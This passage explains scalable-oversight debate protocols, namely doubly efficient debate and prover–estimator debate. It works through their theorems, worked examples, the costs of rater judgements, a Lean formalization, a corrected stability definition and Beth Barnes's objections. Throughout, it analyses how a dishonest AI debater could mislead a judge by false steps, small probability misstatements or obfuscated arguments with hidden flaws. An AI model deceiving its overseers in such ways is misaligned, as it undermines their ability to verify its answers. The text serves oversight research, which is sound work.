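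Later theorists built protocols around both kinds of argument. One makes the debaters write out the argument in full. The other, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, has one debater state probabilities for the subclaims. They accept that it will reject some correct arguments. If a small change in the subclaims' probabilities could overturn the conclusion, the protocol cannot distinguish a true argument from a false one, so it rejects both.

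## Doubly efficient debate: an honest debater with ordinary computing power

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater with ordinary computing power can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the honest debater needs only a little more time than working out the answer directly would take, and the judge needs far less. They called the method doubly efficient because the honest debater and the judge both work within practical limits. In exchange, the debater who claims an answer must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check one at a time.

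### A full transcript and one disputed step

The simplest protocol assumes that human raters always give the same answer to the same question. Everyone knows the question x and the program M that settles it, and Alice claims that the answer is yes.

1. Alice writes out a complete run of M on x, including every answer that she says the judgement oracle gives.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
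3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

Suppose the caffeine plan yields 1,000 studies. For each one, Alice records whether it has a clear methodological flaw and quotes the passage that supports her judgment. If she excludes study 412 for a flaw that raters would not find there, Bob names that entry. The judge then asks a rater about study 412 without looking at the other 999.

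If every entry follows correctly from the earlier ones, the last entry is the answer M gives, so a wrong answer requires at least one false step. Bob finds it by running M himself and comparing his transcript with Alice's. Her first entry that differs from his must be wrong, because all the earlier entries match. An honest Alice has no false step for him to name, so she wins whatever he does. Even with unlimited computing power, a dishonest Alice couldn't reach a wrong answer by correct steps.

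If M runs for T steps, each debater needs O(T log T) steps, meaning at most a fixed multiple of T log T. The judge needs O(l log T) steps, where l is the length of a question to the oracle, and consults the oracle at most once. When T grows from a thousand to a million, the debaters' work grows about 2,000-fold, while the judge's doubles.

The halving game also works for debaters with this much time, as long as the program itself finishes in polynomial time, but the judge must then read about log T complete memory states. The newer protocol avoids this by letting the judge skip most of the transcript.

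Requiring Alice to write everything out also defeats obfuscated arguments. Her full argument that the 617-digit number was prime would have needed a line for each possible factor, more than 10³⁰⁰ in all, so she could never have written it down. The 2023 protocol requires her to write out the full argument, so she can't use that one. If M is a fast test for primes, she must produce a run of that test that ends in "prime", and Bob can find the false line by running the test himself.

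A transcript that is short enough to write can still be far too long for a person to read. If a contract has 500 clauses and any two might conflict, the plan needs a step for each of the 124,750 pairs. The debaters go through every pair, while the judge looks at only one.

### Why there is an opponent

Complexity theorists had already found ways to check a powerful prover without an opponent. Shamir's 1992 theorem (IP = PSPACE) shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted prover. The PCP theorem shows that a prover can encode a proof so that a checker who reads only three randomly chosen bits of it has a useful chance of noticing an error. Both results depend on rewriting the computation as algebra in which one false step causes errors almost everywhere, so random checks can find them.

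That rewriting requires exact rules for every step, and nobody can write exact rules that predict whether a rater will find a flaw in a study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both theorems are false in general for computations that consult a black box.

To explain the difficulty, Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can efficiently check every computation of this kind. Suppose a conclusion depends on each of 1,000 unpredictable oracle answers, and a dishonest prover with no opponent changes one of them. A few random checks will almost certainly miss the change, and cleverer checks don't help because the judge can't infer the changed answer from the other 999. If an opponent identifies the changed answer, the judge can check it with one query.

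A result relativises if it holds whatever black box, or oracle, the parties consult. The debate theorem relativises because the judge can settle a dispute about an oracle's answer by asking the oracle, without needing to know how it works. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to want this property: nobody knows what abilities future AI systems will have.

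One prover can be enough when a computation is what Chen and colleagues call robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers never changes the result. Checking answers at random then works, as it does for an argument that fails only if many of its steps are false. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgement, since a conclusion that a few mistaken raters could overturn means little. Designers can often add robustness by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

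Their protocols don't require either of two AI systems to be truthful, but the judge has to do much more work than in debate. Guan and colleagues reduce that work by restoring the prover to a saved state before each question, so that it cannot adapt its answers to the judge's earlier checks. This fails if the prover can store information somewhere that isn't restored. In their test, the oracle was the kind of digit classifier that judged the 2018 MNIST debates. The judge needed a median of about 76 oracle queries to check computations that used up to 67 million, with roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result.

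Those computations must have been very robust. A judge making 76 independent spot checks reaches that level of confidence only if about 30% of the answers would have to be false to change the conclusion. Questions about a contract that a single bad clause can ruin are far less robust, so the judge still needs an opponent to point out the clause.

### When raters disagree

Real raters often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle answer at random, with a fixed probability of yes for each question. If three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in study 412, the oracle answers yes with probability 3/4. The plan's conclusion therefore varies between runs, and the correct answer is the one it reaches in more than two thirds of them.

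A plain transcript no longer works, for the same reason that the halving game fails for simulations that involve chance: Alice could pick whichever answer suited her about each study, and no single entry would look wrong. The 2023 protocol removes this choice by making Alice state probabilities, which a fair draw then turns into answers. Each step goes as follows:

1. Alice states the probability of a yes, such as 0.75 for "study 412 contains a clear flaw".
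2. Each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.91 give 0.53.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, she records a yes. Since 0.53 is below 0.75, the plan drops study 412.
4. Bob may abort if he thinks that Alice has broken the rules, for instance by stating a wrong probability. The judge then puts the question to many raters, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 0.75.

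If Bob never aborts, the judge accepts the last entry as the verdict. Neither copy sees the other's number before choosing, so the draw is fair as long as one of the two numbers is truly random. One honest debater is therefore enough to stop the opponent from influencing the draw. To win, Bob now has to show that 75% is the wrong figure rather than that study 412 is sound.

Alice can still cheat by misstating many probabilities by amounts too small to detect. Over 1,000 studies, these small errors might add up to a different conclusion. The theorem therefore requires M to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if no oracle probability changes by more than δ, the probability that M returns yes changes by at most K times δ. With K = 2, shifting every rater probability by up to one percentage point can move the probability of a yes by at most two points.

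The judge's and debaters' margins of error depend on a number d, which is 150K in this protocol. Honest Bob almost always notices when a stated probability is off by 3/(4d) or more. The misstatements he misses are all smaller than 1/d, so together they change the conclusion's probability by less than K/d, or 1/150. When the right answer is no, the plan's answer is yes at most a third of the time. Adding 1/150 for the undetected errors, and 1/25 and 1/50 for bad luck in sampling, gives exactly 2/5, the soundness bound. A similar calculation gives honest Alice about a 63% chance of winning when the right answer is yes, slightly more than the theorem's 3/5.

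### What a constant number of judgements means

The theorem promises that the number of human judgements is constant, which means only that it does not grow with T. With raters who always agree, the constant is one. With raters who disagree, the protocol has the judge collect r = 192·d²·log 100 answers after Bob aborts. If K = 1, then d = 150 and d² = 22,500. The proof uses natural logarithms, and log 100 is about 4.605, so

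r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

All of these answers concern a single question, such as whether study 412 has a clear flaw. The judge needs so many because the raters' share of yes answers must lie within 1/(4d) of Alice's figure. For K = 1, that is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Measuring a share twice as precisely takes four times as many answers, so the number needed grows with the square of K.

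The following table applies the formula to four simple plans.

| Plan | K | Judgements to carry out the plan once | Judgements to settle one disputed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one question and return the answer | 1 | 1 | 20 million |
| Return the majority answer to 1,000 questions, each with 75% of raters saying yes | 4 | 1,000 | 320 million |
| The same with a billion questions | 4 | 1 billion | 320 million |
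| Return yes only if all of 1,000 answers are yes, when raters are sure of each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 trillion |

Only the billion-question plan needs fewer judgements with debate. In the other three cases, an overseer would do better to carry out the plan, which would also give the right answer more than two thirds of the time. The theorem guarantees a right answer from debate only three fifths of the time. Debating the last plan takes many judgements because a small shift in every answer changes the plan's conclusion. If raters always gave the same answers, the simpler protocol would settle a dispute about that plan with one judgement.

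K can be as large as a fixed multiple of T, but according to the paper, the protocol saves judgements only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. This condition is easy to miss because the informal theorem on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conference slides does not mention K. It states that a constant number of judgements is enough for any problem that a probabilistic algorithm can solve in time T.

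The judge needs this many judgements only when Bob aborts. The proof's bounds imply that two honest debaters would send a question to the raters in fewer than 4% of debates. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debate without raters and trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. But during training, dishonest play has to produce objections that someone settles, and settling each one would take at least 20 million judgements.

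The published protocol requires about 20 million opinions, but this is not a minimum, because nobody optimised the constants. The proof estimates the sampling error with a loose version of a standard bound, and a tighter one, Hoeffding's inequality, reduces the number from 19.9 million to 3.3 million. Also setting d to 20K instead of 150K reduces it to about 59,000. The same proof then gives completeness of 0.59 and soundness of 0.44, which still leaves a usable gap. A version of the proof written for the Lean proof checker has different constants, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust those. But even 59,000 opinions on one study are far more than anyone would collect, and all these counts still grow with the square of K.

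The debaters also need a lot of computation for a method called efficient. At each step, an honest debater samples 192·d²·log(100T) predictions of what a rater would say. For K = 1 and a plan with 1,000 steps, that is about 50 million predictions per step and 50 billion for the whole debate. A model that could output the right probability directly would not need to sample, but the proof requires that probability to be extremely accurate.

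### Debaters who predict raters imperfectly

The proof requires each honest debater's estimate to be within 1/(8d) of the true probability. For K = 1, this is 1/1,200, or about 0.08 percentage points. Suppose honest Alice estimates that 75% of raters will find a flaw in study 412, and the true figure is 76%. Her error is twelve times the limit. If a dishonest Bob knows the true figure, he can abort, and the judge will almost certainly rule against Alice after 20 million answers.

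The simpler protocol is just as strict, because Bob can win by finding one mistake in Alice's transcript, even if it makes no difference to the conclusion. If Alice predicts each of 1,000 rater answers correctly 99.9% of the time, her chance of writing a transcript without a mistake is only about 37%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest relaxing this requirement by studying debaters whose oracle is only approximately correct. The proof already shows how much error is tolerable when the errors are small and spread evenly over all questions. It does not cover a model that predicts the answers to most questions well and a few very badly, which is a more likely way for a trained model to fail. It also does not cover raters who are systematically wrong.

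### Arguments that nobody can write out

Both protocols assume that everyone knows the plan M in advance. When the plan is part of the answer, Alice supplies what complexity theorists call a witness, evidence that makes the answer checkable. In the caffeine example, the researcher could ask whether caffeine improves learning and leave Alice to produce a plan and justify every part of it. The program M then checks each step of the justification and carries out the plan. The debate proceeds as before, so the judge still looks at only one disputed step.

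This extension covers problems in NP and MA, and its checks include human judgement. The honest debaters run in polynomial time only once they have a witness, and the theorem does not guarantee that Alice can find one. If her claim is true but she cannot produce a sound justification, Bob will find a gap in whatever she writes and she will lose. A ruling against Alice therefore does not show that her claim is false.

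Doubly efficient debate is most limited for answers that an AI system can reach but cannot justify in steps that people can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that very powerful systems may carry out polynomial-time computations that have no human-checkable transcript of reasonable length. A model could write down every multiplication in its neural network, and a judge could check any of them, but this would prove only that the network gave that answer, not that the answer was right. When an answer comes from a physicist's trained intuition, or a model's equivalent of it, there may be no better justification to write down.

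The 2018 theorem covered some arguments too long to write out, but only by giving the honest debater unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether the honest debater can always have an efficient strategy without the argument being written in full. Later work, including the protocol by Li and colleagues, partly answers this question for arguments that still hold when their subclaims change slightly.

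### What a computer has checked

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and from results it has already checked. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) announced a Lean version of the theorem for raters who disagree. He called it "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step", and said he did the work partly to learn Lean.

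The Lean check is useful because the written proof is easy to get wrong: it tracks small errors through T rounds and has separate cases depending on how far Alice's stated probability is from the truth. A reader could overlook a case or a wrongly added error term. The check rules out such mistakes in the version it covered, unless Lean itself has a fault.

That version differs from the published protocol. In the code that Irving posted, the random draw is a fixed part of the rules, so Lean did not check the method by which two isolated copies produce it. The argument for that method is short but depends on keeping the copies isolated, which is an engineering problem. According to the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the formalization measures computation only by the number of oracle queries and does not cover memory use. The Lean theorem is slightly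 stronger than the paper's because it requires the K-Lipschitz condition only for the question under debate, rather than for every question that M might receive.

Lean cannot check whether the definitions describe real people and models. For example, the theorem assumes each rater's answer is an independent random draw. If raters have all read the same misleading article about study 412, collecting 20 million answers will not remove their shared error. Lean would still accept the proof, because the proof concerns raters who answer independently.

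The value of K must also be assumed, because no proof checker can establish it for a plan written in ordinary language. An overseer could shift the raters' answers slightly and measure how much the conclusion's probability changes. If a shift of one percentage point changes it by ten points, K is at least 10. But the condition applies to every possible set of answers, so no number of these tests can set an upper limit on K. That would require a proof based on the plan's structure.

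## Prover–estimator debate: answering hidden flaws with probabilities

Doubly efficient debate prevents obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument, so it cannot handle arguments that are too long to write. In June 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate, which handles some of them. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims and expands one at a time, as in the halving game. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to say which one is false. Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

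When neither debater can locate a flaw, Bob can spread his doubt over all the subclaims instead of having to guess where the flaw is. Alice can't show that his doubt about any particular subclaim is misplaced.

### One round of the protocol

Suppose Alice claims that caffeine improves learning, and everyone has agreed to accept this if at least three of five named studies are sound and support it. Before the first round, Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob states the probability that it is. The protocol draws a random yes or no using Bob's probability, and Alice earns an initial reward if the draw matches her answer. She also says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. The round then goes as follows:

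1. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims, in this case one for each study.
2. Bob states probabilities for the subclaims. He can also say how they depend on each other, for example that two studies used the same data and so stand or fall together.
3. The protocol draws an answer to each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and combines the answers by the agreed rule, in this case a majority vote.
4. Alice is paid according to how far this combined answer lies from the probability that Bob first gave for the claim. She gains if it lies in the direction she predicted and loses if it lies in the other.
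5. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with and says in which direction Bob's probability for it is off.

Alice's score for the round depends on Bob's probability p for the current claim, the combined answer M (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the round's weight w. She earns w(M − p) if she said p was too low, w(p − M) if she said it was too high, and nothing if she said it was about right. Bob loses whatever she gains.

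Step 4 checks whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other. If he gives the main claim a probability of 20% but then says that four of the studies are certainly sound and supportive, the combined answer is yes. Alice then earns 0.8w if she had said that 20% was too low.

The next round repeats this process on the chosen subclaim. Alice might split a claim about one study into claims about its sample, exam and statistics. After d splits she reaches a leaf, which the judgement oracle decides. Alice then gains or loses the difference between the oracle's answer and Bob's probability for that leaf. The weight grows by a factor of ρ in each round and reaches 1 at the leaf. The number ρ measures how sensitive Alice's arguments may be to errors in their subclaims.

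### Why a hidden flaw earns Alice nothing

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero, so Alice gets no initial reward. He then gives each subclaim a one-in-ten chance of being false and adds that exactly one is false. These probabilities are consistent with the zero he gave the main claim, so Alice earns nothing from the consistency check either.

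She now has to bet on a subclaim. Bob has given each a 90% chance of being true. If she says that this is too low, she gains 0.1 whenever she has picked a true subclaim, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when she has picked the false one. With q subclaims, her average gain is

(1 − 1/q) · 1/q − 1/q · (1 − 1/q) = 0.

Betting that 90% is too high also averages zero. A bettor can do better only by knowing something about where the flaw is. In the argument that a 617-digit number is prime, this would mean knowing something about where the number's factors lie.

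Alice can split her chosen subclaim into ten more and hide the possible flaw again. Bob then says that each new subclaim has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being false, and she is no better off. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a program whose author put all its logic into one enormous function. The reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without knowing where, and the author probably doesn't know either.

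Bob's answer works only because Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she knew which subclaim of her own argument was false, she could pick it, say that 90% was too high, and gain 0.9 when the oracle ruled on it. A commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as they would if they were copies of one model, and that some version of "B knows what A knows" has to hold. He expects that if Alice is a stronger model, she will have arguments Bob can't defend against.

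### Stability

Even when Alice is honest and her argument is true, Bob can doubt each part of it a little, and these small doubts may add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Whether they do depends on the rule that combines the subclaims.

The July 2026 version of the paper calls an argument ρ-stable if the probability of error grows by at most a factor of ρ from the subclaims to the conclusion. Suppose the correct answers to the subclaims are z₁*, …, z_q*, and Bob's probabilities produce the answers z₁, …, z_q. If each zᵢ differs from zᵢ* with probability at most ε, then the combined answer must differ from the correct one with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

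In the caffeine example, four of the five studies support the claim, so the majority vote comes out wrong only if at least two of those four are false. If each is false with probability at most ε, the expected number of false studies among the four is at most 4ε, and the probability that two or more are false is at most half that, or 2ε. Bob can reach this limit by pairing the errors, so ρ is exactly 2. With probability ε he makes the first two studies false together, with probability ε the other two, and otherwise all four are true.

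The same calculation gives other values of ρ for other arguments:

| Argument | Errors needed to change the verdict | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five studies, all five true | 3 of 5 | 5/3 |
| Majority of five studies, four true | 2 of 4 | 2 |
| Majority of five studies, three true | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| All five must be true, and all are | 1 of 5 | 5 |
| Majority of 99 studies, 50 true | 1 of 50 | 50 |

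In the last row, an example from Li and colleagues, a single bad paper among the 50 would reverse the conclusion. The table also shows that ρ depends on the facts as well as on the rule, since a majority vote is more fragile when the evidence is nearly balanced than when it is lopsided.

### Why the rewards grow by a factor of ρ

The growing weights stop Bob from escaping by making many small errors. In the five-study example, four studies are true, and we assume here that the judge can rule on each study directly, so one split is enough. With ρ = 2, the initial reward and the consistency check have weight 1/2, and the leaf has weight 1. Alice honestly says that the claim is true. The table shows what she earns on average for several possible responses from Bob.

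| What Bob does | Initial reward | Consistency check | Leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives correct probabilities throughout | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gives the claim 20%, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gives the claim 20%, then spreads matching errors over the studies | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the last case, Bob has to make the majority vote fail with probability 0.8 to agree with his first estimate. Since errors can at most double on the way up, at least one study's probability must be off by 0.4 or more. Alice picks that study and receives the difference from the oracle. If the leaf had weight 1/2 like the earlier steps, she would receive only 0.2 there and 0.3 in total, and Bob would gain by lying.

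The same reasoning covers any number of rounds. Suppose Bob's probability for the current claim is off by e, and his worst probability for a subclaim is off by e′. The combined answer is then wrong with probability at most ρe′, so in a round of weight w, honest Alice earns at least w(e − ρe′) on average. She continues with the worst subclaim, where the weight is ρw, and earns at least ρw(e′ − ρe″). Bob's error on the subclaim can reduce her earnings by up to ρwe′ in the first round, but she gets that amount back in the second. This continues down to the leaf, where the oracle's answer is exact, so Bob can't reduce her earnings there.

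After cancelling, Alice's reward from these rounds is at least ρ⁻ᵈe, where e is now Bob's error on the original claim. Her initial reward averages ρ⁻ᵈ(1 − e). Together they add up to at least ρ⁻ᵈ, whatever Bob does. For three splits and ρ = 2, this lower bound is 1/8.

### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the guarantee in terms of payoffs rather than wins. Alice chooses from a fixed set of strategies, which stands for everything that a model of her kind can do. Questions come from a fixed distribution. The main result, Theorem 6.1, has two parts:

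- Completeness: suppose that, with few exceptions, each question has a ρ-stable argument in which Alice can answer every subclaim correctly. Then she has a strategy that earns at least ρ⁻ᵈ on average on each unexceptional question, against every possible Bob. If a fraction γ of questions lack the stability and a fraction γ have subclaims she can't answer, at most 2γ are exceptions.
- Soundness: for every strategy that Alice might use, some Bob of limited size holds her average payoff over the whole distribution to at most ρ⁻ᵈ · P + η, where P is the probability that she gives the right answer and η is a small margin chosen in advance. Bob's size is O(q·2³ᵠ·n·d²/η²) for questions of length n.

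Provability is the condition that Alice can answer every subclaim. It excludes correct arguments that she could not defend if Bob's estimates led her into an unfamiliar part. Irving explained in the 2025 discussion why stability alone is not enough. One can rewrite any of these problems as algebra over finite fields, which creates plenty of independent evidence for each claim, and that evidence can be turned into stability. But there may be no debater who can answer the resulting questions.

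The bound on Alice's payoff also limits how often she can answer wrongly without lowering her payoff. If she answers a fraction f of questions wrongly, then by soundness some Bob can hold her payoff to (1 − f)ρ⁻ᵈ + η. Honest answers would have given her a payoff of about ρ⁻ᵈ, so she can match that only if fρ⁻ᵈ is at most about η. With ρ⁻ᵈ = 1/8 and η = 1/160, she is wrong on at most about 5% of questions under that condition.

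Theorem 6.2 makes this precise, with further allowances for exceptional questions and for play that is only close to equilibrium. It shows that Alice is right on more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions at every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which she leads. The margin η must shrink in proportion to ερ⁻ᵈ, so greater accuracy requires a larger Bob. Reducing the 5% in the example to 1% requires an η five times smaller, which makes the bound on Bob's size 25 times larger.

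In principle, the known ceiling on a dishonest Alice's payoff also lets an overseer judge from her average payoff whether training has worked.

### True arguments that the protocol rejects

The theorem requires stability only for completeness. Bob can still hold Alice's payoff down when she is wrong, even if her argument is unstable or nobody can answer its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. An overseer who is mistaken about stability will reject some true answers, but the soundness bound still applies to false ones.

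Suppose a contract is safe only if all of its 1,000 clauses are sound, and they all are. Bob says the contract is certainly unsafe because exactly one clause is defective, and each clause has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the one. Alice knows he is wrong, but the most she can do is pick a clause, say that a 99.9% chance of its being sound is too low, and earn 0.001 when the judge finds it sound. In a debate with ρ = 2 and one split, a stable argument would have earned her 0.5.

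Bob would give the same answer if one clause were defective and nobody knew which. A lying Alice would then earn nothing on average, compared with 0.001 for an honest Alice. The two payoffs are almost the same because the two arguments look almost the same to the debaters, so the protocol rejects both.

The designers could allow the honest contract argument by setting ρ to 1,000. But the guaranteed payoff for this single split would then be 1/1,000, which is no better than the chance of finding one bad clause by checking a clause at random.

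Alice needs only one stable argument for each question, however many unstable ones exist. Since unstable arguments earn her little reward, training should push her to look for the stable one. In code review, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, she could provide tests that overlap enough that the program is probably correct even if a few of them prove little. Bob could doubt any single test, but he couldn't consistently doubt the whole program.

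Rejecting unstable arguments makes sense where the evidence is imprecise. The paper compares stability to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers drop each study in turn and see whether the conclusion still holds. Rejecting unstable arguments makes less sense in mathematics. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps has the same ρ as the contract and is worthless if any step fails, but it can still be entirely reliable.

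### Where Bob's probabilities come from

When a flaw's location is completely unknown, Bob's best answer is obvious. But in a real argument, Alice may have partial knowledge, such as that flaws are more common in long subclaims or in subclaims about statistics. Bob's probabilities have to reflect every such pattern she could exploit.

The proof uses indistinguishability. A weather forecaster's probabilities can be wrong on many individual days even though nobody with a given amount of computing power can find a profitable rule for betting against them. Those bettors cannot distinguish the forecasts from the true probabilities. Bob needs probabilities that Alice cannot profitably bet against in this way.

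Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct them as follows, with Alice's strategy fixed:

1. Start with a Bob who gives every combination of answers to the q subclaims the same probability.
2. Look for a test, built from Alice's own strategy, that separates Bob's probabilities from the correct answers by more than a margin δ, averaged over all questions.
3. If there is one, adjust Bob's probabilities slightly in the direction that the test indicates, and go back to step 2.
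4. If there is none, stop.

This is a form of gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, and a standard result limits how many adjustments it can make. The limit depends on q and δ but not on how many tests Alice might use or how hard the flaw is to find. The finished Bob is a circuit that repeats the recorded adjustments, querying Alice's strategy as it runs. Alice can then gain at most 2δ per round by betting against him, and a small enough δ keeps her total gain below η.

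These tests measure Bob's average performance over the distribution of questions, so the guarantee is average-case and he can still be badly wrong on particular questions.

Nobody can carry out this construction, because step 2 compares Bob's probabilities with the correct answers to subclaims that may be too hard for anyone to answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that their algorithm "cannot be run", since finding the correct answers generally takes exponential computing time. The circuit it would produce does not need those answers, so the proof shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but it gives developers no procedure for obtaining him.

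In the 2023 protocol, anyone could write down Bob's honest strategy, but in prover–estimator debate, developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces a Bob with similar properties.

### What "comparable compute" means

According to the abstract of the July 2026 version, an honest debater can win with "computational efficiency comparable to their opponent". Calculating the bound for a small debate gives an idea of what "comparable" covers.

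Take three splits into five subclaims each, so that q = 5 and d = 3. The full argument has 5³ = 125 leaves. With ρ = 2, the honest payoff is 1/8, and η = 1/160 is a twentieth of that. The bound on Bob's circuit is then

q · 2³ᵠ · n · d² / η² = 5 × 32,768 × n × 9 × 25,600 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰ · n.

Each operation in the circuit may call Alice's strategy once. For a 1,000-bit question, or about 125 characters of plain text, the bound is 4 × 10¹³ operations. At a thousand calls per second, that many calls would take about 1,200 years. An overseer could instead have the judge read all 125 leaves.

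Two terms account for most of the computation Bob needs. The first grows exponentially with the number of subclaims q, because Bob's circuit has to represent a probability for each of the 2ᵠ combinations of answers. For a majority vote over 99 studies, this term, 2³ᵠ, is about 10⁸⁹ on its own. The second is the margin η, because Bob has to become more accurate as the honest payoff ρ⁻ᵈ shrinks.

The formula is an asymptotic upper bound. It shows how the computation Bob needs grows as arguments get longer, but it doesn't predict the amount. He could need more than the formula gives, because the O hides a constant factor, or much less, as when he can just say "one in ten each".

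By that measure, the protocol can be worthwhile. If q stays fixed, each extra split multiplies the number of leaves by q. It also multiplies the honest payoff by 1/ρ, so η has to fall by the same factor, and the bound grows by a factor of about ρ². If ρ² is less than q, the bound therefore eventually falls below the number of leaves. With q = 5 and ρ = 2, this condition holds narrowly, since each split multiplies the number of leaves by five and the bound by a little more than four.

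However, even if we set n and the hidden constant to 1, the number of leaves overtakes the bound only at 124 splits if η stays at a twentieth of the honest payoff. The argument then has more than 10⁸⁶ leaves. For any argument that people could otherwise check in full, the theorem gives no reason to think that Bob would need less computation than a full check.

"Comparable" is accurate in the narrower sense that the bound on Bob's compute does not depend on how hard the flaw is to find, so Bob no longer needs to factor the 617-digit number. For fixed q, d and η, Bob's compute is a fixed multiple of Alice's and the length of the question, but that multiple can be in the billions.

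### The error in the first version

The main theorem in the first version of the paper, which appeared on 16 June 2025, was wrong. According to a footnote in the version of 23 July 2026, the error was in the definition of stability, and Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it.

The mistaken definition used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. It was based on how the conclusion could change if each of these stayed within ε of its true value, whatever the earlier answers were. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim on its own.

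The difference matters when errors are correlated. Take the five studies with four true, and let ε be 10%. If each study has at most a 10% chance of being wrong regardless of the others, the chance that two or more of the four are wrong, which makes the majority vote fail, is at most 5.2%. But suppose Bob says that the first two studies are wrong together 10% of the time, and the other two are wrong together another 10% of the time. Each study is still wrong only 10% of the time, but the majority vote fails 20% of the time.

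The old definition ignored this second case, because once the first study has failed, Bob's probability for the second is completely wrong. An argument could therefore count as very stable and still be vulnerable to a Bob who correlates his errors. The corrected definition accounts for such a Bob, which is why ρ is 2 for this vote and why the weights must grow by at least that much.

The correction also bears on which arguments are stable. In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that any argument can be made stable if each of its smallest claims has enough independent pieces of evidence. The method, which goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts, takes a majority vote over the evidence for each claim. Voting works well against independent errors, but Bob can make many pieces of evidence fail together.

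Suppose each clause of the 1,000-clause contract has 99 supporting witnesses, all of them right. A vote on one clause fails only if at least 50 of its witnesses are wrong, so if each witness instead has probability ε of being wrong, the vote can fail with probability up to 99ε/50, or 1.98ε. Over 1,000 clauses, the bound adds up to 1,980ε. Under the corrected definition, the argument is therefore about twice as sensitive with the witnesses as without them. Extra evidence helps when a conclusion still holds without some of its parts, but not when it needs all of them.

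Brown-Cohen and Irving had already pointed out that, in practice, somebody has to know that the evidence is independent, and queries to the judgement oracle can't establish this. They ask whether a human judge who is shown three pieces of evidence could tell if their truth values are independent. Five studies that all relied on the same faulty exam would look like five independent pieces of evidence.

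The paper's acknowledgements thank Lean, the proof assistant used to check the 2023 theorem, for exposing gaps in one author's understanding of earlier versions of the proof, but the mistaken definition still appeared in the published preprint.

### Barnes's objections and the authors' replies

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on the 2025 post, but she didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods like debate. She found the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a little misleading and believed the authors would change it. The July 2026 version still has that title, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

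Her main point was that soundness had never been the hard part, because an overseer can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano had looked for a way to tell certain honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, so that the overseer could accept the honest ones. She wrote that the new protocol doesn't do this for the examples in their 2020 report.

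Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, asked why she held her view. He said that if she had always known that obfuscation threatened only completeness, the result might not be news to her, but it should still be significant news to most people who worry about the problem. He also asked whether she thought the proof's small Bob was too weak a result to matter in practice. She confirmed that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem.

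Prover–estimator debate rejects obfuscated arguments and provably still accepts stable ones, so it achieves more than ignoring every suspicious argument would. But the honest physics arguments from 2019 were as long and fragile as the obfuscated ones, so the protocol would reject both.

Barnes hoped for a fuller solution, a protocol that accepts a long and fragile argument when the debaters understand the subject well enough that they would quickly see which part contained a flaw, if there were one. Debaters often have this kind of understanding. For example, mathematicians who know the theory behind a primality test can tell whether a proposed lemma is right, but nobody can tell which range of numbers contains a hidden factor. Prover–estimator debate does not distinguish between these cases, because it judges an argument by its stability. A fragile but honest proof that every debater understands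 well gets the same low payoff as the contract with 1,000 necessary clauses.

Her other hope was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice. The method for constructing them might fail once debaters know something about how the subclaims fit together, or most of what models know might be supported by a short, stable argument. She thought counterexamples to the second possibility were easy to find, and cited Christiano's example of a model that learned to translate a language without seeing any translations, but she allowed that such cases might be uncommon. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have done better if they had relied more on separate lines of evidence.

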